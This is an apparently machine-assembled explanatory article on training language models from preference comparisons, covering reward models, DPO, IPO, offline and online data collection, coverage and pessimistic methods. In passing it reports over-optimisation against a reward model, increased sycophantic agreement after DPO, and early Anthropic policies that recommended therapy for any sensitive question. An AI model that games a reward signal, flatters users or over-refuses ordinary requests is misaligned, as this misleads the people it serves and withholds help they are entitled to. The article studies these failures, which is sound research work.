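# Learning from offline and intransitive preference data in reinforcement learning from human feedback

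## How models are trained on comparisons, and what this takes for granted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to give responses people prefer. Pre-training teaches a model to continue all kinds of text, good and bad, and nobody has a formula that measures whether an answer is helpful or tactful, so developers collect judgements. A person or another language model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training shifts the model towards responses like the ones picked. Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this approach is practical because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and models.

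Training models on comparisons predates chatbots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. The name RLHF appeared roughly a decade later, with the work on language models.

### The comparison record

A comparison record consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. The chosen poem opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and the rejected one opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides". Lambert got both from the same model but left out the instruction about the letter g for the second, so the label follows from how the poems were produced.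 Most prompts don't allow this, and a judge has to decide which response to mark as chosen.

The label "chosen" means only that an annotator judged a response better than the alternative shown, so both responses may be wrong, or both excellent. Training data usually omits the strength of the preference too. Some early projects asked annotators to mark their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the mark to a win or loss for training.

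Labels also vary with the judge. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs (nine responses make 36 pairs). The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Theorists therefore treat a label as a random draw. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the preference probability P(y ≻ y′) as the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers response y to response y′ for the given prompt. A value of 0.9 means that nine judges in ten would pick y. Researchers cannot observe this probability directly, because each record holds the outcome of only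 one draw. They also cannot tell from one draw whether a judge was careless or had unusual taste.

A policy, written π, is the language model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training, which developers have usually already fine-tuned on sample answers. The formulas below leave out the prompt because they apply to one prompt at a time.

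### From labels to a reward model

Classical RLHF first turns the labels into scores. It assumes that every response y has a hidden score, or reward, r(y), and that the gap between two scores fixes how often one response beats the other:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a preference probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2.2 gives 0.9. Predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them. The difference r(y) − r(y′) is the logarithm of the odds that y wins.

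A reward model is a neural network that estimates these scores. Developers usually take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, they then minimise

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))],

where E is the average over the records. If the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the record adds 0.13 to the loss; if it has them the wrong way round by the same margin, the record adds 2.13. The InstructGPT researchers found that pairs cut from one ranking are far from independent evidence. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, and they had to process all the pairs from a prompt together.

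### Reward with a leash

The next stage trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses without drifting far from where it started. It maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is now the average over responses y that the policy itself generates. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)); it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Moving from a 50:50 split between two responses to 90:10, for instance, costs 0.37. The regularisation strength τ sets the price of each unit of divergence.

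*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. In the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy in small steps. No judge reads these new responses, so the reward model has to extrapolate their scores from the recorded comparisons.

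### Direct preference optimisation

This pipeline is cumbersome, since it trains a second large network and generates text throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, reaches the same objective with neither. It starts from a known fact about the KL-regularised objective: for any reward function r, the best policy has an explicit form,

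π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z.

The best policy's probabilities are the reference policy's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and divided by Z so that they sum to one. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and one has a reward 2 points higher, the better response gets probability 0.98 with τ = 0.5, 0.88 with τ = 1, and 0.60 with τ = 5.

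The formula is of little direct use, because Z is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. But it also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = τ log(π⋆(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(τ log(π⋆(y)/π_ref(y)) − τ log(π⋆(y′)/π_ref(y′))).

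The reward has dropped out, and a preference probability now depends only on the two policies. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π⋆ and fits it to the labels just as one would fit a reward model. Write h for the gap that training opens between the chosen and the rejected response, relative to the reference policy:

h = log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)).

The DPO loss is then

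L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ(τh)].

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with larger updates for records that the current policy ranks in the wrong order. On a test of summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. The models had at most six billion parameters, which is small by later standards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and the two-stage method share the same optimal policy whenever a best-fitting set of finite Bradley–Terry scores exists, even if those scores fit the preferences badly. The proof applies only to exact optima, and real training runs stop short of them, so the two methods may still produce different policies.

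### Identity preference optimisation

The condition that the scores be finite fails if y beats y′ in every record, because a preference probability of exactly 1 requires an infinite gap in reward. DPO's loss then keeps falling as h grows, and the optimum gives y′ a probability of zero whatever the value of τ. Unanimous records are common when each pair has few labels. If the true preference probability is 0.8, three labels all favour the stronger response about half the time. A single label is always unanimous, and the Anthropic dialogue dataset on which Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO has one label for each of its 170,000 dialogues. DPO has no separate reward model, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the two-stage method suffers less in practice because its reward model underfits, which keeps the scores finite and the policy near the reference.

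Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. In place of a Bradley–Terry score, each response gets its average win rate against the responses in the data, which is a number between 0 and 1. The KL penalty stays. Because the win rate cannot run off to infinity, the penalty never loses its grip. A derivation similar to DPO's leads to a loss that again uses only the recorded pairs:

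L_IPO(π) = E[(h − 1/(2τ))²].

DPO rewards an ever wider gap, h. IPO sets a target of 1/(2τ) for the gap and penalises gaps above or below it. Where the labels on a pair conflict, the targets are 1/(2τ) and −1/(2τ), and h settles between them. For a dataset with only two responses, the best gap in favour of the more popular one is as follows:

| Share of labels the response wins | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under IPO |
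|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39/τ | 0.30/τ |
| 99% | 4.60/τ | 0.49/τ |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50/τ |

With a unanimous preference, a 50:50 reference policy and τ = 1, IPO gives the winning response a probability of 0.62 and DPO gives it 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues support IPO with evidence from toy problems with two to four responses, which show the flaw in DPO but don't establish how much it hurts a language model.

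IPO also drops the Bradley–Terry model, but it still ranks responses by a single number, and each response's number depends on the responses it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives IPO's optimal policy as an explicit function of the preference probabilities, the reference policy and the distribution from which the compared responses were sampled. A response that scores well against weak alternatives would score lower against stronger ones.

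### Two assumptions

All of these methods assume that the recorded responses represent those the trained policy will go on to produce. Researchers call this property coverage. The two-stage method depends on it because the reward model has to score text that no judge has read. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues credit DPO with avoiding this step, and it does avoid scoring new responses with a reward model. But the DPO and IPO losses contain only the probabilities of recorded responses, so the loss can keep falling while both responses in a record lose probability to text that appears in no record. The proof that IPO has a unique solution therefore requires that the data come from a distribution that includes every response the reference policy could give.

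The reward model and DPO also assume that a single score per response can account for the outcome of every pairing. Circular preferences break this assumption. For example, among three responses to one prompt, A might beat B with probability 0.9, B might beat C with probability 0.6, and C might beat A with probability 0.7. To match even the direction of these preferences, the scores would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) note in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a population can have circular preferences even when each person's preferences are consistent.

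The two assumptions are connected because the single scale allows comparisons that nobody made to be inferred from those in the dataset. Suppose the dataset compares A with B and B with C, but never A with C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 9 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 2, then A should beat C at 27 to 2, a probability of 0.93, but the true probability is 0.3. More labels on the two recorded pairs would not reveal the error, because scores of 2.60 for A, 0.41 for B and 0 for C fit both pairs almost exactly.

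Nine responses form 36 pairs, but if the preferences fit a single scale, eight well-chosen pairs with enough labels on each can predict them all. Without such a scale, each missing pair is a separate unknown that a fixed dataset cannot fill in. A single scale also means that any mix of pairs linking all the responses leads to the same scores, given enough labels. Otherwise, the fitted scores are a compromise, and Munos and colleagues show that this compromise depends on the policy that generated the responses, even with unlimited labels. The choice of pairs then affects how the reward model ranks responses in the data, as well as its predictions for other responses.

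## Offline, online and sequential collection of preference data

The pairs in a preference dataset depend on when developers collect the labels and which model writes the responses. These choices are separate. Developers can train a model on its own new responses without collecting new labels, and they can collect new labels on another model's responses.

### Labels and responses

Offline data are a set of comparisons that is complete before training begins. Online data grow during training, so a judge can compare responses that didn't exist at the start. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes an online algorithm as one that can keep querying the source of preferences while it trains.

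A response is on-policy if the policy currently being trained generated it. It is off-policy if it came from another model, a person or an earlier version of the same policy. Strictly speaking, responses stop being on-policy as soon as an update changes the policy. In one training stage of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA sampled 16 responses from the model for each of 128 prompts, used all 2,048 in a single update and then sampled new ones.

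The word "online" causes confusion because researchers use it for both distinctions. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, call an algorithm online if it trains on responses from the current policy, even if no person ever reads them. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, call a method online if it collects preference feedback on the changing model's responses during training. Keeping "online" for the labels and "on-policy" for the responses separates the common arrangements:

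| Arrangement | Does a judge label new pairs during training? | Do the responses come from the current policy? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | No | No |
| PPO with a reward model fitted once | No | Yes |
| DPO with a live AI judge | Yes | Yes |
| Training in rounds | Yes, between rounds | At the start of each round |
| Hybrid of old and new pairs | Yes | Only the new ones |

In online collection with AI feedback, the policy generates two responses to each prompt, another language model picks the better one, and the policy is updated with the DPO loss before it generates more responses.

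Training in rounds, or sequential collection, does the same with much larger batches. Developers sample two responses to each of many prompts from their latest models, have a judge label the pairs, train on the result and begin the next round with the new models. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* justifies the large batches on the grounds that updating a language model is expensive. It calls this "iterative RLHF" and reserves "sequential" for methods that update after every pair, so "sequential" can refer to large-batch updates in one paper and single-pair updates in another.

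Each round is in effect a short offline run, because the policy moves away from the one that generated the batch as it trains. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) therefore place what they call "batched on-policy" learning between offline and purely on-policy learning. Their method also trains on responses that GPT-4 wrote, and they concede in a footnote that it is neither entirely online nor strictly on-policy.

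A hybrid method trains on offline and newly collected pairs together. At each step of Bose and colleagues' algorithm, the current policy generates one response and a second policy, built from the policies so far, generates another. A judge labels the pair, which is added to a store of new comparisons. The algorithm then draws a set number of pairs at random from the offline dataset and updates the policy on these and the stored comparisons, using the DPO loss and an extra term that encourages unfamiliar responses.

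### Borderline cases

PPO with a frozen reward model generates new text at every step but adds no new human judgements, because the reward model that scores the text was trained on the original comparisons. Tang and colleagues stress that the online and offline methods they compare both start from the same labelled pairs. They note that in ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the learner usually receives the true reward for each new action.

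In the three-response example, a reward model fitted only to labels comparing A with B and B with C wrongly ranks A above C. Generating more samples of A and C during PPO does not expose this error, but a new label comparing the two could. Sampling may still improve training in other ways, and Tang and colleagues found an advantage for it.

A public dataset whose responses came from other models is off-policy from the first update. Theoretical work often assumes more favourable data. For example, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, define the training data as pairs drawn from the reference policy, which is normally also the starting point for the policy being trained. Such data start on-policy and become less so with each update. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a limit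 on what any method can learn from pairs of this kind. They add that if a different language model wrote the responses, the limit depends on how well that model's output covers the target policy. Both kinds of dataset are offline, so a developer can't tell from that term how far the recorded responses are from the policy's own.

An AI judge gives new labels, but how developers built the judge determines whose preferences those labels express. If they fitted it to the fixed dataset, its labels are extrapolations from the old ones, as with a frozen reward model. A general model such as GPT-4, which Rosset and colleagues use, adds information from outside the dataset, but its labels also reflect its own preferences. Rosset and colleagues treat human and AI judges alike, and the mathematics is the same for both. For a developer who wants to learn what people prefer, though, GPT-4's labels are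 only indirect evidence, because the online data they provide is about GPT-4. Kim and colleagues also warn that repeated training on one AI judge's signals can lead to overfitting or degenerate behaviour.

### Two early examples of collection in rounds

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, describes sequential collection in detail. Crowdworkers held conversations with a model that offered two responses at every turn. In helpfulness conversations they chose the better response, and in "red-teaming" conversations, where they tried to provoke harmful answers, they chose the more harmful one.

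The first batch came from a 52-billion-parameter model that behaved much like an ordinary language model prompted with examples of good dialogue. It held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for red-teaming. For the second batch, the model usually wrote 16 candidate responses, and a preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) trained on the first batch chose among them. This batch held 52,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 2,000 for red-teaming. The last batch came from models that had already gone through RLHF, which the researchers replaced roughly once a week over about five weeks. It held 22,000 comparisons, all for helpfulness.

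The researchers found that their preference models became less reliable at high scores, where they had few examples. A policy trained to score highly should produce the missing examples, so they had workers compare responses from their best policy, then trained new preference models and policies on the old and new comparisons together. They point out that this is not "online" in the conventional sense, because they trained a new model in each round instead of continuing to train the same one. RLHF also tends to make a model's responses less varied, so they kept the data diverse by deploying several models at once, from different rounds and points in training.

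Later pairs were harder to judge. The final preference model predicted the worker's choice in 74% of test pairs from the first batch, 70% from the second and 67% from the last. Bai and colleagues also say that their pool of workers changed and that its quality probably improved, so a difference between early and late rounds may reflect different workers as well as different responses.

Because red-teamers always continued the conversation with the more harmful response, the dataset contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request after the opening turn. Bai and colleagues blame this for early policies that recommended therapy in answer to any remotely sensitive question, and they advise others to let workers choose the better response.

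Meta collected preference data on a larger scale for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators delivered 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, saw responses from two variants of the model and marked how strongly they preferred one of them. Meta trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Before each new version, it gathered comparisons on the latest models, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on responses unlike those in its training data, and the policy's responses change as it is trained. Meta also set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set.

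The collection was partly hybrid from the start, because Meta trained its first reward models on public preference datasets while its own annotations were coming in. These datasets held about 1.5 million comparisons, over a million of them from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The developers later kept some of the public data, even though they mainly wanted to learn what people thought of Llama 2's responses. They saw no harm from it and hoped it would make the reward model harder to exploit. They also began mixing old and new responses in fine-tuning after the third version became worse at rhyming. Up to that version, they had fine-tuned each model only on the best responses from its predecessor.

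### Where the pairs come from now

Neither of these projects replaced its human judges, but developers soon found ways to use a small number of human labels to produce many more. NVIDIA had only about 10,000 human-annotated examples for the model described in its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). The company trained a reward model on them and used it to label a much wider range of synthetic pairs of responses from several models. Earlier versions of the dataset used a general language model as the judge, but NVIDIA switched after the reward model proved more accurate on RewardBench, a test of how well a judge picks the better response.

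NVIDIA's more recent recipes use a judge that writes out its reasoning. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, developers trained a "generative reward model" on existing comparisons from a synthetic safety dataset, NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset and some of the 140,000 human preferences in a collection from the chatbot comparison site LMArena. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses this data with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge. For each pair of responses, the judge generates an analysis of their strengths and weaknesses, a helpfulness score for each and a ranking. During training it compares every pair of fresh responses to a prompt, and the developers combine the results into a reward for each response. The responses are on-policy and the verdicts are new, but the preference data used for the judge predates training. In its use of human labels, this method is closer to PPO with a frozen reward model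 than to Meta's weekly rounds.

The Allen Institute for AI took a different route with its open model OLMo 3. As *Olmo 3* (2025) explains, the thinking version goes through fine-tuning on sample answers, then DPO, and then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the DPO data in the OLMo 3 pipeline it studies:

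| Source of pairs | Number | Who decides which response is better |
|---|---|---|
| "Delta learning" | 125,000 | Nobody: the response from Qwen3-32B always wins against the one from Qwen3-0.6B |
| GPT-judged | 125,000 | A GPT model |
| Conversations of several turns | 10,000 | Not specified; half use synthetic context and half "self talk" |

Delta learning labels preference pairs without a judge, by assuming that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters will write a better response than a model from the same family with 0.6 billion. These pairs are both offline and off-policy, since neither model is the one being trained. Their labels cannot form a cycle, because every chosen response comes from the larger model and every rejected one from the smaller, so a score that ranks the larger model higher fits them all. A developer therefore could not use such data to learn whether people's preferences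 among the same responses form cycles.

The shortcut may also teach unintended habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO. Training on the delta pairs alone produced a higher rate than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested the shortcut on the older OLMo 2 by rebuilding a dataset in which an AI judge had ranked responses from many models. Each rebuilt version takes all its pairs from just two models and labels them by model size alone.

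NVIDIA has also built pairs on the opposite principle. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) assembled 82,000 pairs for its reward model, including 10,000 from the human-annotated HelpSteer2 dataset and 40,000 from HelpSteer3. Some of the remaining pairs match a good response from a weaker model with a bad one from a stronger model. Some of the bad responses came from giving the stronger model a slightly off-topic prompt, much as Lambert got his rejected goldfish poem by leaving out an instruction. Without this step, the paper argues, a reward model could tell the two responses apart too easily.

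These recipes come from developers who publish their data and methods, so they don't show how common each arrangement is across the industry. In these recipes, people still supply some of the comparisons used to build the judges, but a model or a rule labels most of the new pairs.

### What each arrangement costs

DPO on a fixed dataset requires the fewest resources. The developer pays for labels once, or not at all if the data are public. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the supply of public datasets as the main reason off-policy collection is easier. One such dataset, OpenHermesPreferences, contains roughly a million AI-generated preferences.

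PPO with a frozen reward model needs no further labels either, but developers have to train the reward model and generate responses throughout training. Using an AI judge to compare pairs of responses adds more computation, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. Comparing every pair among 16 responses to one prompt takes 120 comparisons.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated rounds of human annotation as effective but "naturally expensive and time-consuming". Developers must recruit and instruct annotators, keep a recent model running for them to talk to, and retrain when a new batch of labels arrives. Anthropic raised its workers' pay when they reported that the models which chose among several candidate responses were slow to answer. The labels are also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their workers' choices only about 63%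 of the time.

Because of this delay, these projects did not update a model after each human judgement. Weekly batches were a compromise that gave people time to label tens of thousands of pairs while the responses still resembled those of the latest model. A live AI judge removes the wait for human labels, but the judgements then no longer come from people. Hybrids need fewer new labels because they reuse old pairs, but developers have to decide how many old pairs to include. Meta settled the proportions for its reward models only after extensive experiments.

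Hu and colleagues, who propose an offline method themselves, give three reasons to keep working on such methods. First, most evidence against them comes from tests of DPO and similar losses, so they suggest that a better offline loss might narrow the gap with online training. Second, researchers who favour fresh data often still use a DPO-style loss in each round, so improvements to the loss would carry over. Third, offline training is simpler, which matters for prototypes and for teams with little computing power.

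Sequentially collected data also become offline data when other groups reuse them. After Anthropic released its comparisons, Meta used about 166,000 of them for Llama 2, and Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on Anthropic's dialogues. The data were fixed and off-policy for these later users, even though Anthropic had matched each round to its own latest model.

A fixed dataset also makes experiments easier to compare. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* could test different learning rates and values of τ on the same pairs, with 1,000 training steps per run. In sequential collection, changing τ in the first round changes the model that generates the second round's responses, which changes every later preference comparison.

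## What a fixed dataset cannot tell: coverage and pessimism

Suppose the policy used to generate a dataset produces the best response to a prompt with probability 1 in 1,000. If it generates 10,000 pairs of responses to that prompt, the best response appears about 20 times among the 20,000 responses, which is enough for a rough estimate of how often it wins. If the probability is 1 in a million, there is a 98% chance that the best response never appears. More labels on the responses that appear would then add no direct evidence about it.

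Theorists measure coverage with the ratio π(y)/μ(y), where π is a target policy whose quality the developer would like to match and μ is the policy that generated the recorded responses. Suppose the target policy always gives the best response. If μ gives that response with probability 1/1,000, the ratio is 1,000, and if the probability is 1/1,000,000, the ratio is 1,000,000. A high ratio therefore means poor coverage. Most of the theory assumes that the reference policy generated the data, so the ratio becomes π(y)/π_ref(y), which also appears in the DPO loss.

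Few real datasets contain thousands of pairs for one prompt, so a reward model has to pool evidence from similar responses to different prompts. In practice, coverage therefore depends more on the kinds of response in the dataset than on their exact wording, which makes it harder to measure.

### How much the data must cover

Global coverage requires the ratio of a policy's probability to the reference policy's probability to be at most C, for every possible policy and every response. For any response, some policy gives it every time, so the reference policy must give each response a probability of at least 1/C. This is an extreme demand for text. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write about 10^47 different ten-token responses. The least likely of them has a probability of at most about 1 in 10^47, so C must be at least about 10^47.

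*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) analyses PPO under a weaker condition called local coverage. This condition bounds the ratio only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy stays below a set limit. Responses that such policies would almost never give can be arbitrarily rare in the data.

Single-policy coverage concerns one target policy and ignores every response that the target wouldn't give. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure it by the average ratio over the target's own responses:

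C(π) = E[π(y)/π_ref(y)], with y sampled from π.

This coefficient is 1 for the reference policy and 1,000 for a policy that always gives the response that the reference policy gives with probability 1 in 1,000. A method with a single-policy guarantee learns a policy about as good as any target that the data cover well. The data always cover the reference policy, so the trained model should never end up much worse than the reference policy.

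### Over-optimisation

Policy training favours responses with high scores, and some high scores are due to luck. Suppose 100 responses each have a 50% chance of beating a baseline response, and a judge compares each with the baseline three times. About 12 will win all three comparisons. A policy that maximises the observed win rate will concentrate on those 12, although they are no better than the rest.

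Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's scores keep rising during training while the real quality of the responses falls. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a one-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts. Before preference training, a judge model preferred its summaries to human-written ones 25.6% of the time. After PPO on an ordinary reward model with no KL penalty, this fell to 7.2%.

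A standard check for overfitting can miss this problem. Developers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs from the same source as the training pairs, so the model may do well on the test and still inaccurately score the responses that the policy later produces. Huang and colleagues ask whether the data lack the necessary information, which no offline method could fix, or whether current methods use the available information poorly. Theory from other areas of offline reinforcement learning suggests that better methods can help.

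### Pessimism

A pessimistic method ranks responses by a cautious lower estimate of their quality. Suppose one response won 3 of 3 comparisons and another won 700 of 1,000 against the same baseline. The raw win rates are 100% and 70%, so an ordinary method that ranks by win rate picks the first.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a lower bound on the true win rate that is wrong at most 5% of the time:

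lower bound = observed win rate − √(ln 20 / (2n)),

where n is the number of comparisons and 20 is 1/0.05. The deduction is 0.71 after 3 comparisons and 0.04 after 1,000. The lower bounds are therefore about 0.29 for the first response and 0.66 for the second, and a pessimistic method picks the second. The first response would need 14 wins out of 14 to overtake it.

With many responses, some bounds will fail by chance, so the method must be more cautious about all of them. Keeping the overall risk of a failed bound at 5% across 100 responses means replacing ln 20 with ln 2,000. The lower bound for the first response then drops below zero, so its three wins establish nothing, while the bound for the second falls only to 0.64.

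The response with three wins may really be the better one, and pessimism accepts such misses in return for a guarantee. Let r̂(y) be the estimated score of a response and w(y) its margin of error, and suppose that every true score r(y) lies within its margin. The method picks the response ŷ with the highest value of r̂(y) − w(y). For any other response y*,

r(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − w(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y*) − w(y*) ≥ r(y*) − 2w(y*).

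A pessimistic method loses at most 2w(y*) relative to y*, however uncertain the other scores are. A method that picks the response ŷ with the highest raw estimate can lose up to w(y*) + w(ŷ), and ŷ may be the least tested response. Guarantees for ordinary methods therefore usually depend on how well the data cover every policy, while those for pessimistic methods depend only on how well the data cover the target policy.

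### Guarantees for pessimistic methods

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) applies this reasoning to preference data. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model and a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features of the response. In a language model, the features could be the output of the network with its last layer removed, held fixed while training adjusts the weights in the sum.

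Their method first fits the weights with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, then collects all the sets of weights that are plausible given the data. The less often the recorded pairs differ in a feature, the wider the range of plausible weights for that feature. For each policy, the method finds the lowest average score that any plausible weights would give, and it returns the policy whose lowest score is highest.

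Comparisons provide information only about differences in reward, so the method has to measure scores relative to a reference. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them provides no evidence about the weight of the first feature, because they share it. A method that scored each response separately would treat both as highly uncertain, even though the shared feature cannot affect which is better. Subtracting (1, 0) from both fixes this, and Zhu and colleagues recommend subtracting the most common feature vector in the data.

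With n comparisons, the pessimistic policy's loss relative to a target policy shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), multiplied by a coefficient that measures how well the data cover the target's features. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same coverage. Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four responses in which a policy that trusts the plain fit loses at least 0.1 on average for every dataset of more than one comparison, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The plain fit becomes accurate for the differences that the data contain, but a policy that trusts it may choose a response whose score depends on other differences.

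Neural reward models learn their features instead of using fixed ones, so *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) allows any class of reward models that contains the true reward and has bounded scores. The preference probability must also be a known increasing function of the difference in reward, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The method keeps every reward model that fits the labels almost as well as the best one. For each policy, it then finds the lowest margin, across these models, between the policy's average score and that of some reference responses, such as those on one side of the recorded pairs. It chooses the policy whose lowest margin is highest.

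Zhan and colleagues also measure coverage differently. For each reward model in the class, they take its average error on the score gap between the target policy's responses and the reference responses, then divide by its typical error on the recorded pairs. The coverage coefficient is the largest of these ratios. Coverage can therefore be good even if the target's exact responses never appear in the data, as long as reward models that fit the data also agree about those responses. If the target policy generated the reference responses, the coefficient is zero, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the target.

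The dataset has to cover whole responses, because judges compare whole responses. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step well isn't enough. If a target policy makes each of 100 tokens 1.1 times as likely as the reference policy does, it makes the complete response about 14,000 times as likely.

These guarantees are more useful for comparing methods than for planning a dataset. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their search for the best worst case is computationally hard in general, and they suggest an approximation that replaces the constraint on reward models with a penalty. Zhu and colleagues say their method may not be directly usable with neural networks. The bounds also grow exponentially with the range of rewards, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, a reward gap of 5 gives a win rate of 99.3% and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%, so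 distinguishing the two takes many labels.

Pessimism also doesn't protect against a wrong model of preferences. In the three-response example, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the other two pairs leads to the false conclusion that A beats C. With 1,000 labels on each of those pairs, every response is well covered, yet the 95% lower estimate of A's chance of beating C is still about 0.92. The margin of error is narrow because the model rules out cycles. Without transitivity, covering the target's responses is no longer enough.

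### Why DPO needs wider coverage than PPO

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee good performance, while online methods need only local coverage. Like Tang and colleagues, they count PPO with a frozen reward model as online, and they assume a single reward explains the comparisons. DPO and PPO need different coverage mainly because they control the KL divergence differently.

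Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy gives only the first two, each with probability 0.5. These two are equally good, and the best policy keeps the even split. But the DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the recorded responses, so a policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 has the same loss as the best policy, as does one with 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. Both have an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy because they sometimes give the third response, which the reference policy never does.

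Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail in this way even if its implicit rewards for recorded responses are individually close to the true rewards, a stronger condition than the loss ensures. They prove a similar result for IPO.

PPO estimates the KL penalty from responses that the policy has just generated, so the penalty rises as soon as the policy begins to give the third response. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the KL divergence of the best policy cannot exceed 2R/τ, and the data only have to cover policies within that distance. Without a limit on the scores, a high enough score could lead PPO to give the third response as well. Developers commonly clip or normalise rewards, whereas DPO's implicit rewards have no natural limit.

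The proof shows that a disastrous policy can fit DPO's loss, but training may not find one. The divergence is also infinite only if the reference policy gives a response a probability of exactly zero, which language models don't normally do. If the reference policy gave the third response once in a million times, a policy that gave it 10% of the time would have a divergence of only about 1.1. Local coverage can also be demanding. With R = 1 and τ = 0.1, the limit on the divergence is 20, which allows a policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 1 in 485 million. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can grow exponentially and assume that it stays reasonably small.

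Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) is designed to give DPO some of PPO's protection. It adds a separate KL penalty to the DPO loss, estimated from fresh responses by the current policy. Unlike the similarly named method of Bose and colleagues, HyPO needs no labels for these responses, and it doesn't use a reward model.

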